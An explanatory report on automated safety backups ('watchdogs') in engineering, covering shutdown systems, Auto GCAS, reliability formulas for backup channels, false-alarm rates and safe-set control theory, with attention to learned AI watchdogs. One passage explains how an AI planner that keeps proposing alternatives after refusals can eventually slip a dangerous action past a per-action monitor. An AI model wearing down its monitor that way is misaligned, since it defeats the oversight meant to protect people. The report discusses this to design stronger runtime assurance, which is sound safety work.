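# Automated Safety Backups: AI as a Watchdog Rather Than the Main Controller

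## What a backup safety function is

An automated safety backup monitors a process that something or someone else controls, and it warns or intervenes only when harm is near. Household examples include smoke alarms and the breakers that cut the current when electricity leaks to earth. Engineers call this arrangement a protection system, a safety monitor or run time assurance, among other names. In this report, *watchdog* means the backup, and *primary control* means the person, mechanism or software that normally runs the process.

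Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this arrangement. Machine learning software, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, can detect dangers that no single gauge registers, but it also makes mistakes that are hard to foresee. Using it as a watchdog while a person or a conventional machine stays in charge seems to offer early warning without depending entirely on the software being right. However, many of the watchdogs with a long record contain no machine learning, so their success is weak evidence that watchdogs based on it will work.

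### The pressure vessel

Suppose a controller keeps the pressure in a steel gas tank at 10 bar by reading a gauge and adjusting a valve. It routinely corrects small disturbances. Then something blocks the pipe downstream, and the pressure rises faster than the controller can correct.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the protections that back up the controller in a typical plant. When the pressure reaches a level that engineers label "high", an alarm calls the operator. At "high high", perhaps 14 bar in this example, a separate system acts. It has its own pressure sensor, its own logic unit and a shutdown valve. When the sensor's reading passes a preset limit, the logic unit signals the valve to close. If that also fails, a mechanical relief valve opens and vents the gas to a flare.

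The blocked pipe is a *demand*, an occasion when the watchdog must act. Demands may be very rare. Engineering standards class a safety function as "low-demand" if it has to respond no more than once a year on average, and Lundteigen's examples include car airbags. A *miss* is a failure to act on a demand, or to act in time. A *false activation* is shutting the valve when there is no hazard.

Engineers can use reliability theory to combine two measures of a watchdog's performance. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the watchdog fails when it is needed, for instance because the valve has stuck. *Coverage* is the share of demands on which the watchdog prevents the harm. Coverage can be the worse of the two, because a working valve may still close too slowly for the fastest surge.

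Shutting the valve puts the tank in a *safe state*, a condition in which everyone can leave the process alone without harm. A spring can make the valve *fail-safe*, so that it closes by itself if the power fails. But a watchdog cannot make every process safe just by switching it off. Lundteigen notes that a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, some chemical plants must carry on until a reaction has finished, and an aircraft must keep flying to an airport.

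All this assumes that the controller and the watchdog fail separately. Suppose they share one pressure gauge, and it sticks at 10 bar. The controller keeps filling the tank, the watchdog detects nothing wrong, and the tank bursts even though every other part works. This is a *common-cause failure*, one fault that disables both. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists less obvious causes in its guidance on plant control systems: a shared power supply, a shared cable route, even the same maintenance staff. Real plants compromise on separation. Lundteigen describes two shutdown systems that share a valve, each with its own electrical device for closing it.

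### Sense, decide, act

Any watchdog has to sense the process, decide whether a hazard is near, and act. In the pressure vessel, the sensor, the logic unit and the valve do these jobs. In a widely used model of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the sequence into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They argue that designers can automate each step to a different degree. A smoke alarm, for example, automates the sensing and the judgement but leaves the action to the people in the house.

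Watchdogs differ most in how they decide when to act. A *hardwired watchdog*, such as the shutdown system on the tank, uses relays, mechanical parts or very simple logic to act when a measured quantity crosses a fixed limit. A *model-based watchdog* uses explicit equations to predict where the process is heading, and acts on the prediction. A *learned watchdog* uses a model trained on data to judge danger, and "AI watchdog" here means a learned one.

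A fixed limit on the tank triggers at 14 bar, whether the pressure has drifted up slowly or surged. Equations for gas flow would distinguish the two earlier. A learned model might detect a vibration pattern that preceded past blockages, if its training data included enough blockages. Control theory deals with where to set the trigger. One product can combine these methods. In many cars with automatic emergency braking, a trained network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and simple arithmetic on distance and speed determines when to brake.

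### How much a watchdog may do

A watchdog's *authority* is what its designers allow it to do once it has detected a hazard.

| Authority | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A person gets an alert and has to act on it | Smoke alarm |
| Limit commands | The watchdog blocks a dangerous command and lets the others through | The interlock that keeps an elevator still while its doors are open |
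| Take over for a time | The watchdog runs the process through the danger, then hands it back | Automatic emergency braking |
| Shut down | The watchdog stops the process, which stays stopped until someone restarts it | The earth-leakage breaker in a house |

Industrial plants have versions of most of these. HSE distinguishes between alarms, interlocks and trips. A trip is an automatic shutdown like the one on the tank. An interlock releases by itself once the dangerous condition has gone, but under HSE's guidance a trip should not reset itself without good justification.

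A warning works only if the person who receives it takes the correct action. For a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to do so on one demand in ten. In an extreme case from May 2016, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times. The warnings could not help because the only person able to act on them was unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the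 ground.

Auto GCAS is a model-based watchdog. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a stored terrain map, and takes over if the path comes too close to the ground. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

### Who runs the process and who watches

In the F-16, a human has primary control and a machine acts as the watchdog. Emergency braking and the hospital systems that check clinicians' orders divide the roles the same way.

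A conventional machine can also have an AI watchdog. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Existing sensors measure only the current hydrogen concentration, and an emergency shutdown triggers when it reaches the lowest level that can burn, about 4 percent. The shutdown is costly and disruptive, so operators would like earlier warning. In the new design, a set of neural networks estimates the size of a leak from the first sensor readings. A second model then forecasts where the gas will build up, with an error band around each forecast. Operators can act on these forecasts.

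The AI in this design only warns, and the backup is a hardwired shutdown with its own conventional logic. The two are not fully independent because they read the same sensors, so a bad sensor could mislead both. The tests used recorded releases of hydrogen in an open-ended channel, where the concentration forecasts were off by about 0.018 on average, a little under twice the sensors' margin of 0.01. Nobody has yet shown that the forecasts would be reliable in the cramped tank room of a ship.

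Such caution is usual among safety engineers. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in their presentation to other specialists, *AI and Functional safety*, expected AI to be used inside an industrial safety function only "in rare cases".

Much current research reverses these roles and puts a simple watchdog over an AI main controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two examples, a small rover and a pendulum that has to balance upright. They treat the neural network as untrustworthy by definition. In the Simplex architecture, the network controls the machine, a monitor checks the machine's state, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor detects trouble.

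An AI primary control can also have a human watchdog. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes Level 2 driving automation, in which the car handles steering and speed together under certain conditions while the driver must stay engaged and ready to take control. HSE's one-in-ten figure comes from industrial plants, not roads, but it is a reason to doubt that a watching human is a strong backup.

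The rest of this report focuses on machine watchdogs over people and AI watchdogs over conventional machines. For comparison, it also discusses systems with AI as the primary control, often because researchers have studied them more closely.

### Why designers separate the roles

A pilot has to complete a mission, save fuel and land on time, while Auto GCAS only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a watchdog is generally easier to verify than the main controller because the check can ignore performance. Engineers can also replace the main controller without repeating the safety verification.

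In an example from *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a neural network estimates how much charge a car battery holds. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself out of control. A small monitor without AI reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The strictest safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers know how to build to a high standard.

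Skoglund and colleagues say the monitor must be able to intervene in every type of failure the complex part can have; otherwise, the complex part keeps some of the responsibility for safety. Their own monitor handles only some faults, so the network still needs its own safety tests.

The promise that the main controller can change freely also has a catch. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a watchdog that checks each proposed action separately and wrongly passes a dangerous one with probability α. Many AI planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else, so even a planner with no ill intent can eventually get a dangerous action approved. If every proposal is dangerous and the watchdog's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes in k attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 5 percent, that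 is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty.

In the paper's remedy, the watchdog certifies a whole set of permitted actions at once, so the 5 percent applies to the set and not to each attempt. Wan and colleagues prove that the resulting safety bound holds for any controller, provided the fallback is sound and nothing can bypass the watchdog. They also prove a limit for cases where two situations look identical to the watchdog but call for different decisions. If the watchdog may certify something dangerous at most 5 percent of the time, it can let the useful action through at most 5 percent of the time. Better software cannot remove that limit, though a better sensor might.

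The case for separation is weaker when the watchdog itself is learned, because its task is still narrow but it is no longer simple. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems in conventional engineering can have failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. The committee adds that learned models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and have trouble recognising such inputs. This is a problem for a watchdog, which has to work in rare conditions where data are scarce. A learned watchdog is therefore worth adding only if it catches hazards earlier than a fixed limit would, or catches a wider range of them. The hydrogen design seems the sensible way to try one, because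 it keeps the fixed limit underneath.

In some processes, the safety function cannot be separated from the control system. Lundteigen points out that in railway signalling, a failure of normal operation can itself be the accident, so engineers build the control system to safety standards from the start.

### What a watchdog costs

Lowering the trip point on the tank from 14 bar to 12 would catch more surges in time, but it would also stop production unnecessarily more often. Which error matters more depends on the process. Hobbs and colleagues contrast an elevator, which must not miss a person in the doorway but may occasionally stop needlessly, with a fighter aircraft, where a needless manoeuvre interrupts the mission. False activations can also lead to misses, because users may switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do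 this with Auto GCAS.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system cannot prevent any if pilots have switched it off. To avoid harm and interference, Auto GCAS must, for example, stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can always interrupt it.

Intervening also carries risks. An airbag that goes off in ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if designers handle the switching badly. Lost service is still a serious obstacle for monitors that check machine-learning software. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, concluded that systems with such monitors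 are not yet available enough of the time for safety-critical use.

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A driver who counts on automatic brakes to catch mistakes may watch the road less closely, so the watchdog has to act more often than its designers planned. This removes part of the benefit, even if the watchdog works correctly.

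### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, which no amount of testing can do. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine departs significantly from the model. Simulations and laboratory tests can put a watchdog through thousands of emergencies without hurting anyone, but they cover only the emergencies that somebody thought to include.

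Experiments with people can isolate the effect of a warning because the researcher decides who gets one, but they are not very realistic. A volunteer in a driving simulator may get more alarms in an hour than a motorist gets in a year, and knows that no crash will hurt. Clinical studies follow real patients, and the better ones count deaths and injuries as well as alarms. But a hospital that installs a new system may retrain its staff at the same time, and separating the two effects takes a careful study design.

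Safety records from cars and aircraft are large enough to show changes in how often rare accidents happen. They seldom show clearly whether a watchdog caused the change, because cars with one tend to be newer and to have different drivers. Accident investigations give the most detail about how a backup failed, often minute by minute. They start from failures, so they cannot show how often the same backup worked.

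Standards and laws are a different kind of evidence because they record what engineers and legislators judged acceptable, sometimes after things had gone wrong. A failure rate in a standard is a target for designers, not a measure of how often systems have failed.

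## Reliability theory: how much safety a backup adds

Engineers estimate what a backup is worth with one multiplication:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the pipe below the gas tank blocks once every ten years, and the hardwired shutdown system fails one time in 200 when it is needed. Ignoring the relief valve, the tank bursts about once in 2,000 years instead of once in ten. Halving the number of blockages would help as much as halving the shutdown system's chance of failing when needed.

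This estimate counts only breakdowns of the shutdown system. Suppose a working valve still closes too late for one surge in 20. Coverage then falls to about 94.5 percent, and the tank bursts roughly every 180 years. Reliability theory has good tools for analyzing broken valves but weaker ones for valves that work but close too late. Learned watchdogs may help mainly with late closure.

### Hidden faults

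Faults in a pump that runs all day show up quickly, but a shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it seizes, nobody knows until someone tests it or it has to close. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard estimate of the probability that such a device will fail when needed.

If dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate λ and the time between tests is τ, the probability that the device has already failed at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next. Because a demand can come at any time between tests, the relevant probability is the average, about λτ/2.

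With one fault per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), λτ/2 is about 0.0044, or one failure in roughly 230 demands. The valve has an undetected fault for an average of 38 hours a year. Testing twice a year halves both the probability of failure and the hours of undetected fault.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws its lessons from the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, warns that passing a partial test does not prove that the whole protection function will work. A plant may test the pressure sensor and the logic but not the valve, because closing the valve stops production. Hidden faults in the valve then accumulate until someone tests it fully.

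A single plant can hardly check its own failure rate, λ, because faults are so rare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with two faults per million hours, tested yearly, would run for about 56 years before a test found its first fault.

This model describes wear and breakage, but not design faults. A mistake in a program is present from the first day, and a test finds it only by happening to trigger it. The same is true of a trained neural network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning will always give the same wrong answer to the same input. Chance affects only which inputs it receives. A learned watchdog therefore has two failure probabilities: λτ/2 for its camera and computer, and the share of hazards that its model misjudges. Testing the equipment more often reduces only λτ/2.

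### A second valve

If the plant adds a second, identical shutdown valve, either valve can protect the tank. Multiplying 0.0044 by itself gives about 0.000019, but Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for such a pair, (λτ)²/3, gives 0.0000256, a third more. The result is higher, even though the valves fail independently, because the plant tests both on the same day and both are most likely to be broken late in the year. When two risks rise and fall together, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages.

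Common-cause failures make a much bigger difference. In a simple model, a fraction β of all faults disables both valves at once. These shared faults act like one more component that can disable the pair by itself, and they add βλτ/2 to the pair's failure probability. If β is 10 percent, that probability becomes 0.00046. The second valve then makes the tank about ten times safer, compared with 170 times under the formula that ignores common causes. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three devices, two of which must work, common causes account for about 87 percent of the total failure probability.

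Maintenance can also undo the benefit. If operators take both valves out of service for a month whenever they find a fault in one, and keep the plant running, those repair periods contribute 0.00146, which is 57 times as much as the pair's independent hidden faults.

No single β holds for all accidents. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* explains that engineers can judge a barrier's independence only relative to the other barriers and to a particular scenario. Two detectors that rely on different physics may still share an interlock and an actuator, or depend on the same configuration procedure.

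### Hard demands

Suppose two teams write shutdown software separately, and each version fails on one demand in 1,000. Both versions will fail together more often than once in a million demands, which would be the rate if their failures were independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some demands are harder than others, so a demand that makes one version fail is more likely than average to make the other fail too.

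A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the others. Each version then fails on one demand in 1,000, as before. But the chance that both fail on a hard demand is one in 100, so the pair fails on one demand in 10,000. That is 100 times the failure rate given by the simple product, which is one in 1,000,000.

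In general, the probability that both fail is

p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB describe how likely each version is to fail on each kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far the two find the same demands hard. The mathematics is the same as for the two valves tested on one day, with difficulty in place of the time since the last test. The valves' extra term is easy to calculate. For software, assessors seldom know the covariance and have no easy way to estimate it.

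Littlewood and Rushby do not conclude that a second version is useless. The diverse software in Airbus flight controls has flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure. But nobody can calculate in advance how much safety a particular second version will add.

Some assessors have multiplied the two channels' failure probabilities anyway. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call this dangerously optimistic. They also reject the more careful-sounding defence that each channel is really much better than its stated figure, so the product must be safe, because no one knows how to weigh the caution in the two figures against the dependence between the channels. Discussions of layered safeguards for AI systems now use the same multiplication, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*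 (2026) likewise makes it conditional on the layers failing independently.

### The possibly perfect backup

Work on a nuclear power station led two researchers to discover one arrangement in which multiplying is legitimate. In the early 1990s, one of them helped assess the reactor protection at Sizewell B in England, where either of two systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system is conventional software, with no machine learning. Besides tripping the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts, and it runs to about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and does far less.

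Littlewood and Rushby noticed that a device this simple might contain no design faults. They call a channel *perfect* if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran. An assessor cannot be sure that a channel is perfect, but can give a probability that it is imperfect. In the argument below, which leaves out hardware breakdowns, A is the complex channel and B is the simple one.

1. The reactor is unprotected only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
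2. A perfect B never fails. So the reactor can be unprotected only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B: it fails every time A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it. It does not depend on which demand arrives, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

The result is an upper bound:

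P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

The fourth step does not hold for ordinary pairs of channels, because whether A fails on a demand and whether B fails on it both depend on how hard the demand is. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, so it does not vary with the demand.

The assessor's beliefs about A and B can still depend on each other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and that B contains the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby represent all such doubts with a term C, the probability that something shared by both channels is wrong, and assume that the system is certain to fail if so. For small values, the bound becomes C + P(A) × P(B).

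They suggest 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) for C, 10⁻³ for A's failures and 10⁻² for B's imperfection. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands, and half of it comes from C. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, does the same calculation with 10⁻³ for B's imperfection and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making the backup's assumed imperfection ten times less likely therefore cuts the total by slightly less than half. Further improvement to either channel would barely lower the total, because British nuclear guidance recommends that no assessor claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

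The proof is sound, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Evidence for perfection can come from a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. A single test failure disproves the claim, and the engineers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience putting numbers on imperfection, and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

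### A formula for systems that run all the time

Sizewell's protection waits for a demand. On an aircraft, a monitor more often watches a main system that works continuously and raises an alarm when that system becomes unsafe. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound on risk per hour, given here in slightly simpler notation:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂)

The first half covers misses. F is the rate at which the main system fails dangerously, P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures, and c₁ is the cost of a miss. The second half covers false activations. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them, G is the rate at which it would raise them if so, and c₂ is the cost of each one. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of misses and false activations caused by anything the main system and the monitor share, such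 as a sensor.

If a main system fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in about 14 months, and P₁ is 10⁻³, dangerous failures get past the monitor at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in over 1,100 years. If both also rely on the same sensor, and it misleads them together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about once a century. A perfect monitor would lower that total only to 10⁻⁶, while a separate sensor that cut the shared rate to 10⁻⁸ would lower it tenfold. The hydrogen design described earlier has this shared-sensor problem.

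Sharing between the backup and the main system can be harmless if designers choose carefully what to share. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a self-driving car in which the safety layer reuses some outputs of the machine-learning software. The safety guarantee still holds if those outputs come from functions independent of the one being guarded, such as lane detection, which the car needs to get right anyway.

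A backup can miss only when there is a demand, but it can activate falsely at any time. If a backup prevents one accident a century, and that accident would cost 1,000 times as much as a false activation, ten false activations a year cancel the benefit. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that where a false activation is costly, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that G is small, 10⁻³ may be enough.

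The formula also assumes that the monitor checks the right quantity. Littlewood and Rushby discuss two Airbus incidents in which the monitored quantity was a poor indicator of the actual hazard, and they see little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor in such cases. On the gas tank, 14 bar is a better sign of an imminent burst in some surges than in others, and an argument that the monitor is perfect cannot account for that variation. A learned watchdog is an attempt to fix this weakness of the hardwired one.

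### Why most alarms can be false

Protection channels typically check the process repeatedly, in some designs many times a second, and very few of those checks coincide with a hazard. Suppose one check in 100,000 does, and the watchdog detects 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other checks. Ten million checks then include 100 hazards, of which the watchdog catches 99. The other 9,999,900 checks produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the roughly 10,100 alarms are real.

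In symbols, if p is the share of checks with a hazard, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Better detection hardly changes this. Raising s from 99 to 100 percent adds one real alarm to the 99. The false-alarm rate decides almost everything:

| False alarms per safe check | False alarms in ten million checks | Share of alarms that are real |
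|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 91% |

Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on what the watchdog has the authority to do. It may be fine if an alarm only triggers a check by a slower but better sensor, but it would be unacceptable if the watchdog shuts down a factory.

A common remedy for false alarms is to wait for a second alarm before acting. If errors on successive checks were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Detection would drop only to 98 percent, and about nine alarms in ten would be real. But a learned watchdog that mistakes a shadow for a person in one camera frame will probably do so again in the next, because the two frames are nearly identical. Waiting also delays the response, and there may not be enough time for a second check during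 a fast surge.

### What a learned watchdog loses

No one would seriously expect a neural network that reads camera images never to make a dangerous mistake. If B is such a network, the probability that it is imperfect is close to 1, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound for the whole system is close to the failure probability of A alone. The learned backup may be preventing most accidents, but the bound does not reflect this. The assessor still has two fallible channels with an unknown covariance.

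In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer to place as little trust as possible in the learned parts of a system. However, a guard simple enough to verify may perceive too little of its surroundings to be useful, and one that perceives more will probably need machine learning itself. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticise the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

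Pai's paper attempts to assign a failure probability to a learned watchdog, a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain the main protection, and the system is a backup in case they are distracted. Losing the warning has only minor consequences, so the target is lenient by aviation standards. The network may fail to confirm a sign on no more than two taxi operations in 10,000.

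The network gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai treats each image as an independent trial and works backwards from the target to find that a network is good enough if it misses the sign in at most 10 percent of images. At a 10 percent miss rate, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 5 in 100,000, well within the target.

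This result, in which a mediocre component seems to add up to a good system, depends on the images being independent, and Pai says they are not. All 12 show the same sign in the same light. A network could recognise nine signs out of ten in every image and never recognise the tenth, perhaps because that sign is dirty. It would meet the 10 percent requirement exactly but still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

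Pai answers that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the system on realistic sequences. That is reasonable, but the safety claim then depends on testing. By a rule of thumb in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, claiming 100,000 hours without failure at 99 percent confidence requires nearly 500,000 hours of failure-free operation. The software must stay the same throughout, and the conditions must match those of its future use. By the same ratio, the sign detector would need about 23,000 approaches to different signs without a miss. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and admits that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

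### Almost perfect channels

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues tried to relax the requirement that a channel be perfect. They call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on demand is below ε, a number small enough that the channel will probably never fail while in use. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99 percent chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε must be about 10⁻⁴.

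The bound changes only slightly:

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − P(B)) + P(A) × P(B)

Here P(B) is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The new term accounts for the chance that B fails despite being quasi-perfect. The formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's when ε is zero.

An assessor does not know P(A) and P(B) exactly, and this uncertainty can dominate the estimate of the system's failure probability. In one of the paper's examples, ε is 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 and 95 percent confident that P(B) is below 1 percent. The assessor can then be at least 90 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than two demands in ten million. But the guaranteed bound on the average failure probability is 5 percent, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails. If the assessor can also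 set firm upper limits on both channels' failure probabilities, the bound drops to about five in a million.

The main advantage of quasi-perfection is that tests can support it. Zhao and colleagues start from a 22 percent chance that B has no faults, a figure taken loosely from an old experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed. With ε at one in a million, the chance that B is not quasi-perfect is at most 74 percent after 100,000 tests without failure, and at most 0.014 percent after ten million. Under the older all-or-nothing definition, the bound is still 76 percent after ten million, because no number of successes can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely.

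This method seems to suit learned watchdogs, which are easy to test many times, at least in simulation. The 22 percent is an obstacle, however, because Zhao and colleagues note that the method needs some initial belief that the system is completely free of faults. Without that belief, successful tests do not raise confidence in quasi-perfection. The belief is plausible for a short program that someone has proved correct, but hard to defend for a neural network with a known error rate.

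### When better detection is enough

A learned watchdog can still be the better choice if the existing protection fails mainly because it acts too late or on the wrong signal. Suppose a fixed limit prevents harm on 95 percent of demands, and nearly all the rest are surges too fast for it. A learned watchdog that missed one demand in 100 would cut accidents by four-fifths, and this gain would not depend on the theory of perfection.

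If the learned watchdog comes first, as in the hydrogen design, fewer demands reach the fixed limit underneath, but that drop can make the safety gain look larger than it is. In a plant with 100 surges, 90 slow and 10 fast, a fixed limit that stops all the slow ones and half the fast ones leaves five accidents. If a learned watchdog is added that stops every slow surge but no fast ones, the plant's records will show 90 percent fewer demands on the fixed limit, but there will still be five accidents. The fixed limit will now fail on half of the demands it gets instead of one in 20.

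A different learned watchdog might recognise half of the fast surges by their vibration and none of the slow ones. It would act on only five surges in 100, but it would halve the accidents if the fixed limit still stopped half of the remaining fast surges. To find out how much safety the learned layer adds, an operator therefore has to test it on the demands that the existing protection misses.

Learned watchdogs are easier to justify where existing protection is poor, because showing an improvement takes less evidence. By the rule of thumb above, about 460 demands in a row without a miss would show, with 99 percent confidence, that a watchdog misses no more than one in 100. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, so this would be a large improvement, and a process with frequent demands could provide the evidence in a reasonable time. Showing that a watchdog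 matches a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands would take about 46,000 demands in a row without a miss, far more than a plant with one demand a year will ever have.

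## Control theory: how a watchdog decides when to act

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, offers ways to calculate the last moment at which a watchdog can still prevent harm.

### Unharmed is not the same as safe

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. They call the collection of all states that obey the safety rules the *constraint set*. The *safe set* is the smaller collection of those states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules with the brakes and steering it has. The car is still in the constraint set, but it left the safe set some time ago.

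A watchdog has to act before the process leaves the safe set. If it waits until the process reaches the edge of the constraint set, it acts too late to prevent the failure.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. A set of states S is safe if it lies entirely within the constraint set and if, from every state in S, some series of commands keeps the process in S. There may be many such sets, and a watchdog that uses a smaller one than necessary will sometimes intervene when the process could safely have continued. The largest possible set depends on the machine as well as the rules, so better brakes enlarge it and worn tyres shrink it.

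### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At speed v, the distance it needs is

distance = 0.2v + v²/16

A hardwired watchdog might brake whenever the obstacle is within 40 metres. The table compares that limit with the distance the car needs.

| Speed | Distance needed | Result of a fixed 40 m limit |
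|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | under 3 m | Stops with 37 m to spare |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 29 m | Stops with 11 m to spare |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 62 m | Hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s |

The limit is right only at about 24 m/s. Raising it to 62 metres would protect the car at 30 m/s but make it undriveable in a car park. Fixed limits suit processes whose conditions vary little. For a factory truck that cannot exceed 5 m/s, a 3-metre limit is simple and nearly ideal.

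A model-based watchdog measures the car's speed and calculates its stopping distance, so it brakes 29 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s and 62 metres away at 30 m/s. Its mistakes come from wrong assumptions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 54 metres. A watchdog that still assumes 8 m/s² will brake at 29 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

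Engineers can guard against this by requiring safety for every value in a stated range. If grip may allow braking at anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the watchdog must always brake at 54 metres, which is 25 metres too early on a dry road. A learned estimate of grip could recover some of that distance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that different kinds of learned model can support. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error band to each prediction, can support a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. If it estimated the available braking at 7 m/s², give or take 1, the watchdog could assume 6 and brake at 37 metres. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the machine, offers no guarantee of its own.

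Pedestrians are a harder problem, because the formula cannot predict whether someone standing at the kerb will step out. If the watchdog treated every pedestrian as already in the road, it would stop the car at every bus queue. If it waited until someone stepped out, a car travelling at 20 m/s could not avoid hitting a person less than 29 metres ahead. A network trained on footage of pedestrians might recognise earlier that someone is about to step out, and at that speed an extra half a second of warning gives the car 10 more metres in which to stop.

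But the network can rely on wrong assumptions that are hard to find. Any engineer who reads the braking formula can see that it assumes a dry road, but can't find a network's assumptions by reading the millions of numbers inside it. For example, the network may have learned that people facing away from the road stay where they are, because they usually did in the training footage.

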